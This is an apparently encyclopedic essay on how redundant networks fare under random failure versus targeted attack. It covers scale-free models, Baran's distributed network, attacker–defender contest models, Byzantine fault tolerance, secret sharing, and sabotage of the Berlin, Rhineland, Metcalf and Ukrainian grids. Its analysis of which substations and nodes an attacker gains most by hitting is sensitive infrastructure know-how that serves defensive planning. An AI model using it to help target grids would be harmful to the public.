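A network may be useless long before it reaches the threshold at which its last large cluster disappears, because that cluster may already be very small. In the example with 100 hubs, the threshold is 99%, but random loss of half the nodes leaves 56% of the survivors in the largest cluster, and random loss of 90% leaves only 11%. The homogeneous network has a lower threshold but withstands moderate random failure better, keeping about 80% of the survivors in its largest cluster after losing half its nodes.

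Link, LaViolette and colleagues made this objection about the Internet in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*. They studied networks in which many nodes have only one link and are cut off when the neighbour at the other end fails. In a network with roughly the Internet's reported link counts, deleting each node with probability 0.5 left only about 25% of the survivors connected.

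In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks* (2009), Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume reviewed the proofs and reran the experiments. They accepted the basic results as true and important but found them "much less striking than generally thought", with smaller differences between failures and attacks than researchers often claimed. They thought simple facts explained much of the difference. One such fact may be that removing hubs also removes many links. In the example with hubs, an attack on 1% of the nodes removes three-quarters of the links.

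Maps of real networks can also produce conflicting results. In one experiment the web fell apart at 6.7%, but Albert and Barabási cite work by Broder and colleagues, who used crawls covering 200 million pages and found that the web withstood the removal of every page with more than five links.

### Whether hubs hold the Internet together

The popular claim that a few hubs were the Internet's "Achilles' heel" alarmed people because the Internet was famous for surviving the loss of routers. Li, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, replied that the number of links per node doesn't show where the important nodes are. To show this, they drew four networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links but were connected differently.

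One of the four followed the scale-free pattern, with its hubs in the middle. Another imitated the way an Internet provider builds a network. Technology limits the total traffic a router can process, so a router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Providers put routers with many links at the edge, where each gathers traffic from many customers with modest needs. The core consists of a few very fast routers that all connect to one another and have few links each.

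Li and colleagues measured how much traffic each network could carry between its users, given the limits on the routers. They removed nodes and let the traffic find new routes:

| Network | Intact | Best-connected routers removed | Most important routers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs in the middle | 6 billion bits per second | falls apart | falls apart (the same routers) |
| Built like a provider's network | 297 billion bits per second | 274 billion bits per second | falls apart |

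In the provider's design, losing the routers with the most links reduced traffic between the remaining users by about 8%. The hub design was vulnerable in the way the experiment of 2000 predicted, but even when intact it could carry only about 2% as much traffic as the provider's design, so no provider would have built it.

The example shows that link counts alone can't establish that a network's hubs are its weak points, but it doesn't show that the Internet can withstand an attack. The provider's network also broke down when it lost a few routers. The only difference is that these were the fast core routers, which have few links. An attacker would have found them by knowing how much traffic each router carried, but not by counting links.

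The two sides also represented the internet at different levels. Li and colleagues modelled the physical connections between routers. Each node in Albert and colleagues' map was an "autonomous system", which can be a provider's entire network and contain hundreds of routers. To remove the top 3% of nodes, an attacker would have to shut down about 186 of these networks completely. That is a far larger operation than breaking a few hubs, unless the routers share a flaw that lets the attacker disable them together.

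Li and colleagues also doubted that the Internet's routers follow a power law. They attributed many reports of a power law to ambiguous data and statistical errors.

### The busiest substations in the US grid

Power grids are a harder test for the theory because electricity flows along every available path, not just the shortest. When a line fails, its current shifts to all the remaining paths, including distant ones. Many network models instead pass the load of a failed node to its nearest neighbours. Researchers using such models reached opposite conclusions about the US grid. One group found that attacks on the busiest nodes did the most harm. Wang and Rong argued in 2009 that attacks on nodes carrying little power could cause disproportionately large failures, and their paper attracted attention from the US government and *The New York Times*.

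Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared such measures with a simulation of power flows. They used planning data for 40 areas of the eastern United States grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes (buses). The simulation removed up to ten nodes and recalculated the flow on every line. Relays disconnected badly overloaded lines, and the simulation recalculated the flows until no more lines tripped. If the grid had split, the simulation adjusted the generators in each part to match demand, and cut off customers if there was still too little power. They measured the size of the blackout as the share of demand that went unserved.

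| Ten nodes removed | Average blackout |
|---|---|
| The busiest | 72% |
| Chosen at random | 20% |
| The least busy | 5% |

The attacker's choice of targets, at most 3% of the nodes, therefore made the blackout more than three times as large as a random choice would have. The results contradict Wang and Rong's prediction, although the two studies measured how busy a node was in different ways. The results also show that an attack can do disproportionate damage in a network without extreme hubs. Several studies have found that the share of power-grid nodes with a given number of links falls exponentially as that number rises, as in a homogeneous network, but some nodes still carry far more power than others.

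Measures based only on the map of the grid predicted the blackouts poorly. Connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach, had a correlation of 0.477 with blackout size over all the simulations, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% still caused very large blackouts because the overloads spread. The worst attack also depended on the measure. Attacking the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths lengthened routes the most, attacking the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, and attacking the busiest nodes caused the largest blackouts.

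The percentages are rough. The simulation began by matching each area's supply to its own demand, whereas real areas can import power from their neighbours or spread problems to them. It also used simplified, linear power-flow equations. LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* that Hines and colleagues did not check their results against the full equations and tried only two measures based on the map. Still, the ordering of the three results is plausible, since losing a busy node forces more power onto other lines.

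The N-1 criterion covers the loss of the busiest element, but not ten losses at once. In the simulation, even ten random losses blacked out a fifth of demand. The often-repeated claim that losing nine substations could black out the United States concerns the same kind of attack on a far larger scale.

### Attackers who know only part of the network

The attackers in these experiments have a complete and accurate ranking of the nodes, but real attackers may have an old map or none. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* examines the cases in between with a parameter, α (alpha), that sets how strongly the attacker favours well-connected nodes. When α is zero, the attacker chooses at random. An attacker with even a slight preference for hubs, as one with very little knowledge might have, can destroy a scale-free network by removing a comparatively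 small fraction of its nodes.

An attacker can target hubs preferentially without a map of the network. In the example with 100 hubs, a node picked at random has only a 1% chance of being a hub. But if the attacker follows one of that node's links, the node at the other end is a hub about half the time, because hubs have about half of all the link ends. An attacker who chose every target this way would have to remove about 6% of the nodes to break the network, compared with 1% using a perfect map and 99% choosing at random. Keeping the map secret therefore helps, since the attacker must remove about six times as many nodes, but the network still loses most of the protection it had against accidents.

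Hiding some of the hubs has a similar effect. If the attacker finds 95 of the 100 hubs and misses five, the largest cluster shrinks to about a tenth of the original nodes, but the network does not break up completely.

These calculations assume that a network's links show which nodes matter. When they don't, partial knowledge can be useless or even counterproductive. An attacker who chose targets in Li and colleagues' provider network by counting links would have reduced its traffic by 8%. In Hines and colleagues' simulations of the grid, an attacker who targeted low-traffic nodes, believing them to be its weak points, would have caused an average blackout of 5%, a quarter of what random attacks would have.

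An attacker may also need information that is harder to get than a map. LaRocca and colleagues note that models based only on a grid's layout need little data, while models of power flows need the capacity and electrical properties of the components and the demand at each point. Hines and colleagues got their data through a federal procedure for requesting sensitive information about energy infrastructure, and removed the locations. But an attacker who wants to hit the busiest substations doesn't need to simulate a cascade. Knowing roughly which ones are large may be enough, and large substations are hard to hide.

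### Networks that resist both kinds of loss

Hubs are not an unavoidable result of having spare links. The same 20,000 links can make a network very fragile or fairly sturdy against an attacker, depending on how evenly the 10,000 nodes share them. The formula for random failure, and its extension to attacks, give these breaking points:

| Links per node | Random failure | Best-connected nodes first |
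|---|---|---|
| 100 hubs with 202, all others with two | 99% | 1% |
| Varying by chance around four | 75% | 36% |
| Exactly four for every node | 67% | 67% |

Giving every node the same number of links makes a network somewhat less tolerant of accidents, but it also means an attacker learns nothing by ranking the nodes by their number of links.

The last figure is too favourable if the attacker recounts links after each removal and picks nodes that still have four. But even a perfect attacker must remove at least a third of the nodes to break this network, whereas 100 removals are enough to break the one with hubs. Small fragments of a random network contain almost no loops, and a fragment without loops has fewer links than nodes. The attacker must therefore bring the number of links below the number of nodes. Each removal takes away one node and at most four links. After r removals, 10,000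 − r nodes and at least 20,000 − 4r links remain, so r must be more than 3,333.

Whether more redundancy helps depends on where it goes. Suppose the owner adds 10,000 links. Placed at random in the homogeneous network, they raise the average to six links per node. The breaking point rises from 75% to 83% for random failure and from 36% to 54% for attack, so an attacker has to remove 50% more nodes. In the network with hubs, extra links between hubs don't help against an attack on the hubs, because removing the hubs removes those links too. If the owner puts the new links between ordinary nodes instead, losing all 100 hubs leaves about 14,900 links among 9,900 nodes, an average of three per node, which is enough to keep most of the nodes in one cluster.

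Spreading links evenly can make routes longer. In the 2000 experiment, the intact scale-free network had shorter routes than the intact homogeneous one because its hubs acted as shortcuts. Airlines run hub airports for much the same reason. In a power grid, a designer may also be unable to spread the load, because demand is concentrated in cities. Hines and colleagues suggest guarding the substations that carry the most power, have the most links or lie on the most routes, which leaves the hubs in place but makes them harder to remove.

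The breaking points in the table also depend on the assumption that surviving links can carry any amount of traffic. Albert and Barabási warn that when a highly connected router fails, its traffic may overload other routers, so that one removal causes many more failures without further action by the attacker. Alternative routes therefore need enough spare capacity to handle the loss of the busiest nodes, which is far more than an average failure requires.

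## The case for: every added component can add to the attacker's work

Engineers were designing networks without hubs decades before the 2000 experiment. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied whether the US military could still communicate after a nuclear attack. The Air Force relied on AT&T's telephone network, and Baran concluded that a few well-placed bombs could disrupt communications across the country, according to the website History of Computer Communications.

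### Baran's network

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared three network layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects to one switching centre, so one bomb can disconnect them all. A decentralised network has several regional centres, so an enemy has to destroy a few of them. Baran proposed a distributed network, which has no centres and connects each station only to its neighbours.

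To avoid a central control point, Baran had each station choose routes for itself. A counter on every message recorded how many stations had relayed it. A station used the counters on incoming messages to learn which of its links offered the shortest route to each destination. If that link was busy or destroyed, the station immediately used the next best. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with no knowledge of where the others were, messages were taking efficient routes within half a second.

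Baran measured redundancy as the ratio of a network's links to the minimum needed to join all its stations, so a network at level 3 has three times the minimum. He simulated 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid, destroyed some of them, and counted the survivors in the largest group that could still communicate, treating smaller groups as lost. Networks with little redundancy split into disconnected groups under light attack. At level 3 or 4, almost every surviving station could still reach the others, even after the loss of perhaps half the stations. Raising redundancy further improved the results only slightly.

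The spare links were useful only because stations could choose routes after the attack. Baran also simulated a network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes, all fixed in advance. This network lost many connections even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable. If each route passes through ten other stations and the enemy destroys 10% of all stations, a given route survives 35% of the time, and all three fail 28% of the time.

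However, *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (Baran, 1965) describes the simulated destruction as random, so the simulation is a better test of accidents than of an enemy who chooses targets. Baran thought that aiming would gain the enemy little. To cut a network in two across 32 links with 90% confidence, the enemy would need 288 weapons, nine per link, each with a 50% chance of working. Even then, almost half the stations would remain in one group, and the raid would fail if the enemy had overlooked a link. He therefore treated an even attack on all the stations as the worst case.

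That conclusion holds at best for unreliable weapons. An attacker who can reliably disable any chosen station does far better by aiming. In an 18-by-18 grid with links only between neighbours, destroying two complete rows and two complete columns, 68 stations or 21% of the total, can leave no group larger than 36. A random loss of 21% would leave nearly all the survivors in contact. If weapons work only half the time, however, the attacker would need about ten per station, or 680 in all, to be 90% sure of destroying all 68. The same 680 weapons, spread evenly over the network, would destroy three-quarters of the stations.

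Baran argued for redundancy because he wanted a system that an enemy could destroy only at "the price of destroying n of n stations". An earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (Baran, 1962), states that for this to work, the damage must look roughly independent for each added element. A steady increase in the number of elements then brings an exponential gain in reliability. Bombs come close to meeting this condition if the stations are far enough apart, because a bomb that has destroyed one station is no help against the next.

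### Four attacks on thirteen servers

Attacking several computers may or may not take separate work for each target. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Internet's root name servers, which computers consult to look up a website's address. In 2004 there were 13, at sites around the world, and any one of them was supposed to be able to keep the service going.

| Attack | Effort compared with attacking one server |
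|---|---|
| Physically attacking every site | Close to 13 times |
| Guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each server | 13 times |
| Using a software flaw that all the servers share | Hardly any more |
| Corrupting one server in a way that corrupts the whole service | No more, and there are 13 servers to try |

The first three rows differ only in how much work each additional server takes the attacker. If the first server takes 100 hours and each of the other 12 takes d hours, the total is 100 + 12d hours. With separate passwords, d is 100 and the total is 1,300 hours. With a shared flaw, d may be 1, which makes the total 112 hours.

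Redundancy can work even better against saboteurs than against independent faults when the sites are far apart. A small team attacking a server in one country can't attack another elsewhere at the same time, so the loss of one server makes the simultaneous loss of another less likely. But distance doesn't protect against a software flaw, and it may not help against attackers who flood servers with traffic from hijacked computers. Such attackers pay little for their computers, so needing many more may not hinder them much.

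The same servers can therefore defend well against one attack and poorly against another. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is familiar from accidental failures, where nobody expects a spare processor to help in a power cut.

### Attack and defence as a contest

The attacker's chances also depend on how hard the defender works to protect each component. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, treats every component as a contest between the two sides. In the simplest version, a component falls with probability

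A/(A + D)

where A is the attacker's effort against it and D is the defender's effort to protect it. Equal efforts give each side an even chance.

Suppose both sides have the same total effort and divide it evenly among three components. Each component still falls half the time, but the system's chances depend on how many components it needs:

| Components that must survive | Chance that the system falls |
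|---|---|
| One of three | 1 in 8 |
| Two of three | 1 in 2 |
| All three | 7 in 8 |

A single component that received all the effort from both sides would fall 50% of the time. If both sides instead spread their effort evenly over three components and one survivor is enough, the attacker has to win all three contests, and the chance of that is 12.5%. The attacker can't improve on this by concentrating. For example, putting half the effort into one component and a quarter into each of the others lowers the chance to 11%. If two components must survive, the attacker needs to win any two of the three contests, and the chance of that is 50%, the same as for the single component. The spare still helps a system that needs two components, which would fall 75% of the time without it.

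Hausken attributes the difference to a substitution effect, which favours whichever side needs only one win. That is the defender in a parallel system and the attacker in a series system, where every component must work. Bier, Cox and Azaiez give an example in the opening chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (Bier and Azaiez, 2009). If every American post office had installed equipment to sterilise anthrax, and the public had known about it, attackers might have sent anthrax by Federal Express instead.

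The general formula is Aᵐ/(Aᵐ + Dᵐ), where m is the intensity of the contest. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. As m grows, a small advantage in effort becomes more decisive. With one survivor needed and effort spread evenly, the system falls this often:

| Attacker's total effort | One component, m = 1 | Three components, m = 1 | One component, m = 4 | Three components, m = 4 |
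|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the defender's | 33% | 4% | 6% | 0.02% |
| Equal to the defender's | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Twice the defender's | 67% | 30% | 94% | 83% |

Against a stronger attacker, redundancy helps a great deal when the contest intensity m is 1 but only a little when it is 4. Hausken associates low intensity with dispersed targets separated by barriers, as in the trench warfare of the First World War, and high intensity with concentrated targets. Spreading components out may therefore help both by making the attacker fight for each one and by making superior force less decisive.

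An even split is not always the defender's best plan. With equal totals and m = 4, a defender could secretly put everything into one component and leave the other two unprotected. An attacker who spread the effort evenly would win only 1 time in 82, instead of 1 in 8. But an attacker who expected this would try to guess the protected component, so the defender would have to choose it at random. Kovenock and Roberson criticised Hausken's model for leaving out such random strategies and argued that its solutions hold only under restrictive conditions. Hausken replied in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (2010) that the original paper had already stated the conditions, but agreed that random strategies needed study. Hausken also pointed out that neither side had evidence about which conditions are realistic.

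The model's assumption that components are independent is a more serious limit on the case for redundancy. Hausken's rule is to treat components that depend heavily on one another as a single component. Three servers with the same exploitable flaw would then count as one, and the system would fall 1 time in 2 instead of 1 in 8. Shared software can also help the defender, since one patch may protect all three servers for little more than the cost of protecting one.

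### Spares, protection and decoys

So far the three components have been assumed to cost nothing. In practice, money spent on spares can't also be spent on protecting them. Levitin and Hausken (2008) study this trade-off in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*. They measure damage as unmet demand and let the attacker choose between attacking every component and attacking only some.

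In a small example of the trade-off, the defender and the attacker each have 12 units of money. Each component costs the defender 2 units, and whatever is left pays for protection. The system needs only one surviving component, and m = 1.

| Components | Left for protection | Each component falls | System falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 8 | 60% | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 67% | 30% |
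| 4 | 4 | 75% | 32% |
| 5 | 2 | 86% | 46% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Three components are best, and five are only slightly better than one. If components cost 1 unit each, the best number rises to six or seven, and the system falls about 9% of the time. If they cost 4 units each, two components are barely better than one, with the system falling 56% of the time instead of 60%. The last row shows 100% because the formula assumes that any attack defeats an unprotected component. Hausken describes an alternative formula that gives an unprotected component some chance of surviving, which may be more realistic for sturdy equipment or a distracted attacker.

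The defender can also use decoys, such as dummy missile launchers or "honeypots", computers that look valuable but exist only to attract intruders. With equal total efforts and no decoys, all three real components fell 12.5% of the time. If the defender adds three free decoys that the attacker can't recognise, the attacker's best plan is to attack all six targets, which halves the effort against each real component. Each then falls 1 time in 3, and all three fall only 4% of the time.

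However, decoys can't replace real spares. One real component with two decoys falls 25% of the time, twice as often as three real components, because a decoy uses up the attacker's effort but can't take over the work. Decoys are also useless in an accident, and attackers can often recognise them. If the attacker can pick out all three decoys in the example with six targets, the risk returns to 12.5%.

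Levitin and Hausken (2009), in *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, found that the best number of real components falls steadily as those components become more expensive or more vulnerable, while the best number of decoys can rise and then fall. One likely reason is that a defender first replaces expensive spares with decoys, but eventually the few remaining real components cost so much that they use up the money for decoys.

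### Which component to protect

*Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) examines how a defender should divide protection among components. Seth Guikema summarises its results in a chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*. If a series system faces a single attack by someone who knows its defences, the defender should try to make every component equally hard to defeat, since the attacker will choose the weakest. Parallel systems are often easier to defend, and the best plan for them depends on the budget, the chance of an attack and how much protection the money buys for each component. In both kinds of system, risk is harder to reduce if the attacker knows the defences.

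In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, Azaiez and Bier (2004) consider a defender who tries to deter an attack by making it as expensive as possible, hoping the attacker can't afford it. The attacker attacks the components one at a time, and stops after disabling the system or finding that it can't be disabled.

Suppose two parallel components each take 10 units of effort to attack. The strong one survives an attack 80% of the time and the weak one 20% of the time. An attacker who starts with the weak one will usually defeat it and then have to attack the strong one, so the average effort is 18 units (10 + 0.8 × 10). Starting with the strong one takes only 12 units on average (10 + 0.2 × 10), because the attacker usually fails and can give up. A sensible attacker therefore starts with the strong component.

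Suppose the defender can make the attack on one component 5 units more expensive. Reinforcing the weak component raises the average cost of the whole attack from 12 to 13, because the attacker seldom gets as far as attacking it. Reinforcing the strong component raises the average cost to 17. Azaiez and Bier conclude that reinforcing the stronger of two parallel components can burden an attacker more than reinforcing the weaker one.

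This rule assumes that attacks on different components succeed or fail independently, and that protection raises the attacker's costs without lowering the chance of success. In the example, an attacker who persists defeats both components 16% of the time, wherever the defender spends the money. Azaiez and Bier acknowledge that the approach is poorly suited to some computer attacks, because those attacks cost so little that a teenager can afford them. Against such attackers, the defender has to reduce the chance of success.

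### Components that lie

In all these models, a defeated component stops working. A hacked server may instead keep running and send false information, perhaps different information to each server. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. This problem led to designs that keep a group of computers in agreement even if an attacker controls some of them.

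A system usually needs 3f + 1 components to withstand up to f traitors, so four can withstand one traitor and seven can withstand two. For example, suppose four servers keep a bank's accounts, and one of them may be a traitor. They can't wait for all four to approve a payment, because the traitor might never answer, so they act when three agree. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, and at least one of these is honest. An honest server won't approve two conflicting payments, so a thief can't spend the same money twice.

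Three servers would not be enough to tolerate one traitor. They would have to act when two agreed, and any two different pairs share only one server. If that server is the traitor, it can approve a payment to Alice with one honest server and a payment of the same money to Bob with the other.

The same argument applies to n servers, up to f of which may be dishonest. The system must act on n − f approvals, and any two sets of n − f servers share at least n − 2f members. At least one shared member is certain to be honest only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Some designs need fewer servers if they use digital signatures and can rely on messages arriving on time.

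A group of this kind needs more than two-thirds of its members to stay honest, which is hard to ensure against a strong attacker. If each server falls half the time, as in the contest between equals, the attacker captures at least two of four servers 69% of the time and the necessary three of seven 77% of the time, so both groups are less safe than a single server. If each server falls 10% of the time, the attacker defeats the group of four 5% of the time and the group of seven 3% of the time, and both are safer than a single server. Large groups become safer as they grow only if each server's chance of falling is below a third, which in the simplest contest requires the defender to spend more than twice as much as the attacker.

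Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar trade-off for systems that vote on whom to trust. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for compromised voters to force a decision, but also makes the system more likely to reach no decision.

### Secrets in pieces

Copying a secret, such as the key to an encrypted archive, protects against loss but makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one copy. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented in 1979, divides the secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to recover it but k − 1 reveal nothing.

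For k = 2, Shamir's method uses a straight line. Let the secret be 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The shares are the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on this line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Someone with only one point could draw a line from it to any possible secret on the vertical axis. For larger k, the owner uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that fewer than k shares give no information about the secret.

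Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing what each holder keeps, and a fire or saboteur has an independent 10% chance of destroying it:

| How the owner stores the secret | Thief learns it | Owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 10% |
| Five complete copies | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five shares, any three of which recover it | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Five complete copies almost eliminate the risk of loss but quadruple the risk of theft. Five shares reduce both risks more than tenfold, because a thief must steal three shares and a saboteur must destroy three.

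Byzantine fault tolerance and secret sharing both assume that the attacker can't compromise more than a fixed number of components at once. The limit is one of four servers, or two of the five shares. An attacker who finds a flaw common to all four servers can compromise them all, and voters that are copies of one AI model are vulnerable in the same way. Calculations that treat the servers or shares as independent, like those in the table, don't cover such an attack.

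A patient attacker may also collect shares one at a time over several years. The owner can prevent this by regularly issuing new shares of the same secret and having the holders destroy the old ones. In the straight-line example, the owner could keep the secret at 7 but change the slope from 3 to 5, which makes the new shares (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). A thief who stole (1, 10) before the change and (2, 17) after it would have points from two different lines and calculate the secret as 3.

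## What happened when attackers struck grids built with spares

Attackers have struck several power grids that had spare capacity. Some attacks caused no outage, while one left thousands of Berlin homes without electricity for more than four days.

| Attack | What the attackers hit | What could take over | What it shared with the target | Who lost power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, January 2026 | 15 cables on one bridge | Duplicate high-voltage cables | The bridge | 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses, for up to about 100 hours |
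| Rhineland, September 2026 | Lines near one substation, which cut off five generating units | Reserves and power stations across Europe | No location | Nobody |
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | 17 transformers at one substation | Other lines and power stations | No location | No major outage |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | The control systems of three distribution companies | Other lines, and switching by hand | The lines shared the control system; switching by hand did not | About 225,000 customers, for up to six hours |

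### Berlin: redundant cables on one bridge

Early on 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge over the Teltow Canal, near the Lichterfelde power plant in south-west Berlin. Five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables failed within 42 minutes.

The high-voltage cables were redundant under the N-1 criterion, but they all crossed the canal on the same bridge. The city's grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, confirmed this in the official reply to *Stromausfall im Berliner Südwesten am 3. Januar 2026* (Hansel, 2026), a list of questions from a member of the city's parliament. The operator pointed out that the N-1 criterion requires a spare but not a separate route for it.

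The cables went into service between 1972 and 1983. Erik Landeck, the head of Stromnetz Berlin, told a parliamentary committee that the designers of the time had planned mainly for technical faults and not for attacks like this one (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll* [hearing transcript], 2026). If a cable fails because its insulation has aged, it makes little difference whether its spare is one metre or one kilometre away, but a fire can destroy both cables if they are only a metre apart.

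Berlin's reliability record did not reflect the problem. In 2024 the average customer lost power for 8.7 minutes, well below the German average. At that rate, a customer would take almost 700 years to accumulate the 100 hours that the worst-affected households went without electricity in January.

Stromnetz Berlin knew about the weakness because it regularly searches its network for such points. It had moved one cable system off the bridge at the end of 2024 and was about to move the second. According to Landeck, if the company had moved both in time, everyone would have had power again shortly after the fire, even though many cables would still have burned. He blamed part of the delay on the permits needed to lay cables under public streets.

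Attackers had also struck Berlin's grid in September 2025, in the district of Johannisthal. Afterwards, Stromnetz Berlin added security at substations, network nodes and the pylons where overhead lines end, according to *Härtung der kritischen Infrastruktur* (Ahmadi, 2026), another set of parliamentary questions and answers. The next attackers chose a bridge, which looks like the substitution effect in Hausken's model, where protecting some targets diverts the attacker to others. But the bridge also had fences and other barriers, and the attackers may have chosen it even without the new security elsewhere. Franziska Giffey, the city's senator for energy, said they had deliberately picked a critical point. About 99% of Berlin's 35,000 kilometres of power lines are underground, so only a small part of the network is exposed.

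Redundancy elsewhere limited the damage. The burned cables supplied six substations, and four kept running, partly because they had other connections. The other two failed, but the operator restored power to some of their customers by switching them to other parts of the network. Stromnetz Berlin's *Following the arson attack in Lichterfelde* (2026) reports that 4,000 households were reconnected this way in one afternoon. More than 40 large emergency generators, some from other German states, supplied further customers. By the early hours of 7 January, about 20,000 households still had no power, so more than half had regained it before the main repair was complete.

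For that repair, crews laid more than 300 metres of new high-voltage cable, because the heat had fused the old cables into a lump. They worked on two fixes at different sites, either of which would have been enough. The one at the bridge was finished first and restored power to the remaining customers on the afternoon of 7 January. The other was ready two days later.

Five hospitals, a waterworks and three sewage pumping stations kept running throughout on their own emergency generators, which shared neither a location nor a fuel supply with the cables. The district heating network also had backup power, but many homes could not use its heat because they had no electricity.

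Stromnetz Berlin changed its planning rules several years before the fire. When it replaces or adds main cables, it now puts them on separate routes or at different depths. Older cables stay where they are until they are replaced. The city government refuses to disclose how many similar bottlenecks exist, so outsiders can't tell whether the bridge was typical. BDEW, an energy industry association, wants the law to keep more technical information about infrastructure from the public, as Wehrmann (2026) reports in *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks*.

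### The Rhineland: five generating units and no blackout

On the evening of 1 September 2026, an attack near a substation in the Rhineland took five coal-fired generating units at two of the energy company RWE's power stations off the grid. RWE (2026) put their combined capacity at 4,200 MW. Consumers did not lose power. Chronicle.lu's *German power grid under fresh sabotage attack, police say* (2026) reports that Amprion, which operates the area's transmission grid, said the grid had remained stable.

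Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserve for a sudden imbalance of at least 3,000 MW. The five units can produce 40% more than that together, but they may have been producing less at the time. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) reported that most of them were feeding power into the grid. In the same article, Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian blackout expert, said a 3,000 MW outage had proved manageable. If his figure is right, the attack cut off about as much power as the reserve must cover.

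This makes the incident a fairly demanding test of the grid, though it doesn't show how much more the grid could have withstood. A second loss of the same size, before the slower reserves had taken over, would have exceeded what planners had prepared for.

The five units, like the Berlin cables, shared a weakness that let one attack disconnect them all. Unlike in Berlin, the replacement power came from stations across Europe, which an attacker at one German substation could not reach. Three of the units were running again by 3 September, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Vollbetrieb erst kommende Woche nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk in Bergheim* (2026), and RWE expected full operation the following week.

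Earlier that day, an attack on lines in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, had caused two short circuits and temporarily shut down a unit at the Jänschwalde power station. The broadcaster DW reported that this caused no outage either, but Leonhard Gandi, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute, found the Brandenburg attack more alarming. He thought the grid would be in a critical situation only if attackers hit several facilities or key nodes at once, and a second attack on the same day brought that possibility closer.

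Investigators then found equipment for further attacks. RWE (2026) announced on 4 September that police had told it the day before about devices near a substation at Dormagen, and that the devices had not affected its power stations. By 7 September, the authorities had found 21 devices near power lines in Saxony, according to The Insider. On 8 September, police arrested a 48-year-old man near another power station in the Rhineland.

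Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026) reported on 10 September that federal prosecutors had taken over the case. Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, said everything pointed to a man acting alone who had intended to continue. Letters claiming responsibility called generating electricity from fossil fuels a crime. Rhein-Zeitung asked in the headline of *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026) whether there had been more than 160 targets, a figure the Pforzheimer-Zeitung report does not mention.

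An N-1 grid is relatively well protected against a lone attacker, even one with many targets. If the attacks come hours or days apart, operators can make the grid secure again after each one, so it has to withstand only one loss at a time.

Redundancy also gives the police more time. Christian Rehtanz, an energy researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, told The Insider that the more effort a disruption takes, the more likely the attacker is to be detected. An attacker who ran an independent 20% risk of arrest with each attack would have an 80% chance of completing one attack but a 13% chance of completing nine. A group that strikes nine places at once doesn't give the police time between attacks, but it needs more people and preparation, either of which could expose it.

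### Metcalf and the nine substations

On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 large transformers. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, avoided a major outage by rerouting power around the substation, and power stations in Silicon Valley increased their output. Repairs took 27 days. In Berlin, about 20,000 households had no power until the cables were repaired. If enough other routes survive, customers keep their power during a slow repair, although the grid has less spare capacity.

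The attackers struck Metcalf in the middle of an April night, when demand was low. The other routes would have had less spare capacity on a hot afternoon, when air conditioners raise demand. The attack therefore shows that a grid can lose a major substation without a blackout, but not that it can do so at any hour of the year.

The attack alarmed Jon Wellinghoff, who then chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US grid regulator. FERC's staff modeled what would happen if attackers hit several substations at once. The United States has about 55,000 substations, of which FERC had identified 30 as especially important. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2014 that losing nine of those 30 on a hot summer day could black out the country from coast to coast.

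The claim applies only to nine carefully chosen substations. If nine failed at random, the chance that at least one was among the 30 would be about 1 in 200. The gap between random failure and attack is therefore even larger than in Hines and colleagues' simulations.

To black out the whole United States, attackers would also have to collapse three largely independent grids, one in the east, one in the west and one in Texas. An internal FERC memo quoted by the newspaper went further and warned that the country could be without power for at least 18 months. But people who repeat the claim often leave out that this scenario also included the destruction of a transformer manufacturer, which would have made replacements harder to get.

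David Ortiz, an Energy Department official familiar with the study, thought it might overstate the danger. He argued that electrical systems are built to be resilient and that attackers would have difficulty disabling so many sites. Only the first objection concerns the accuracy of the model. FERC could be right that losing the nine substations would cause a national blackout even if no plausible group could destroy them all.

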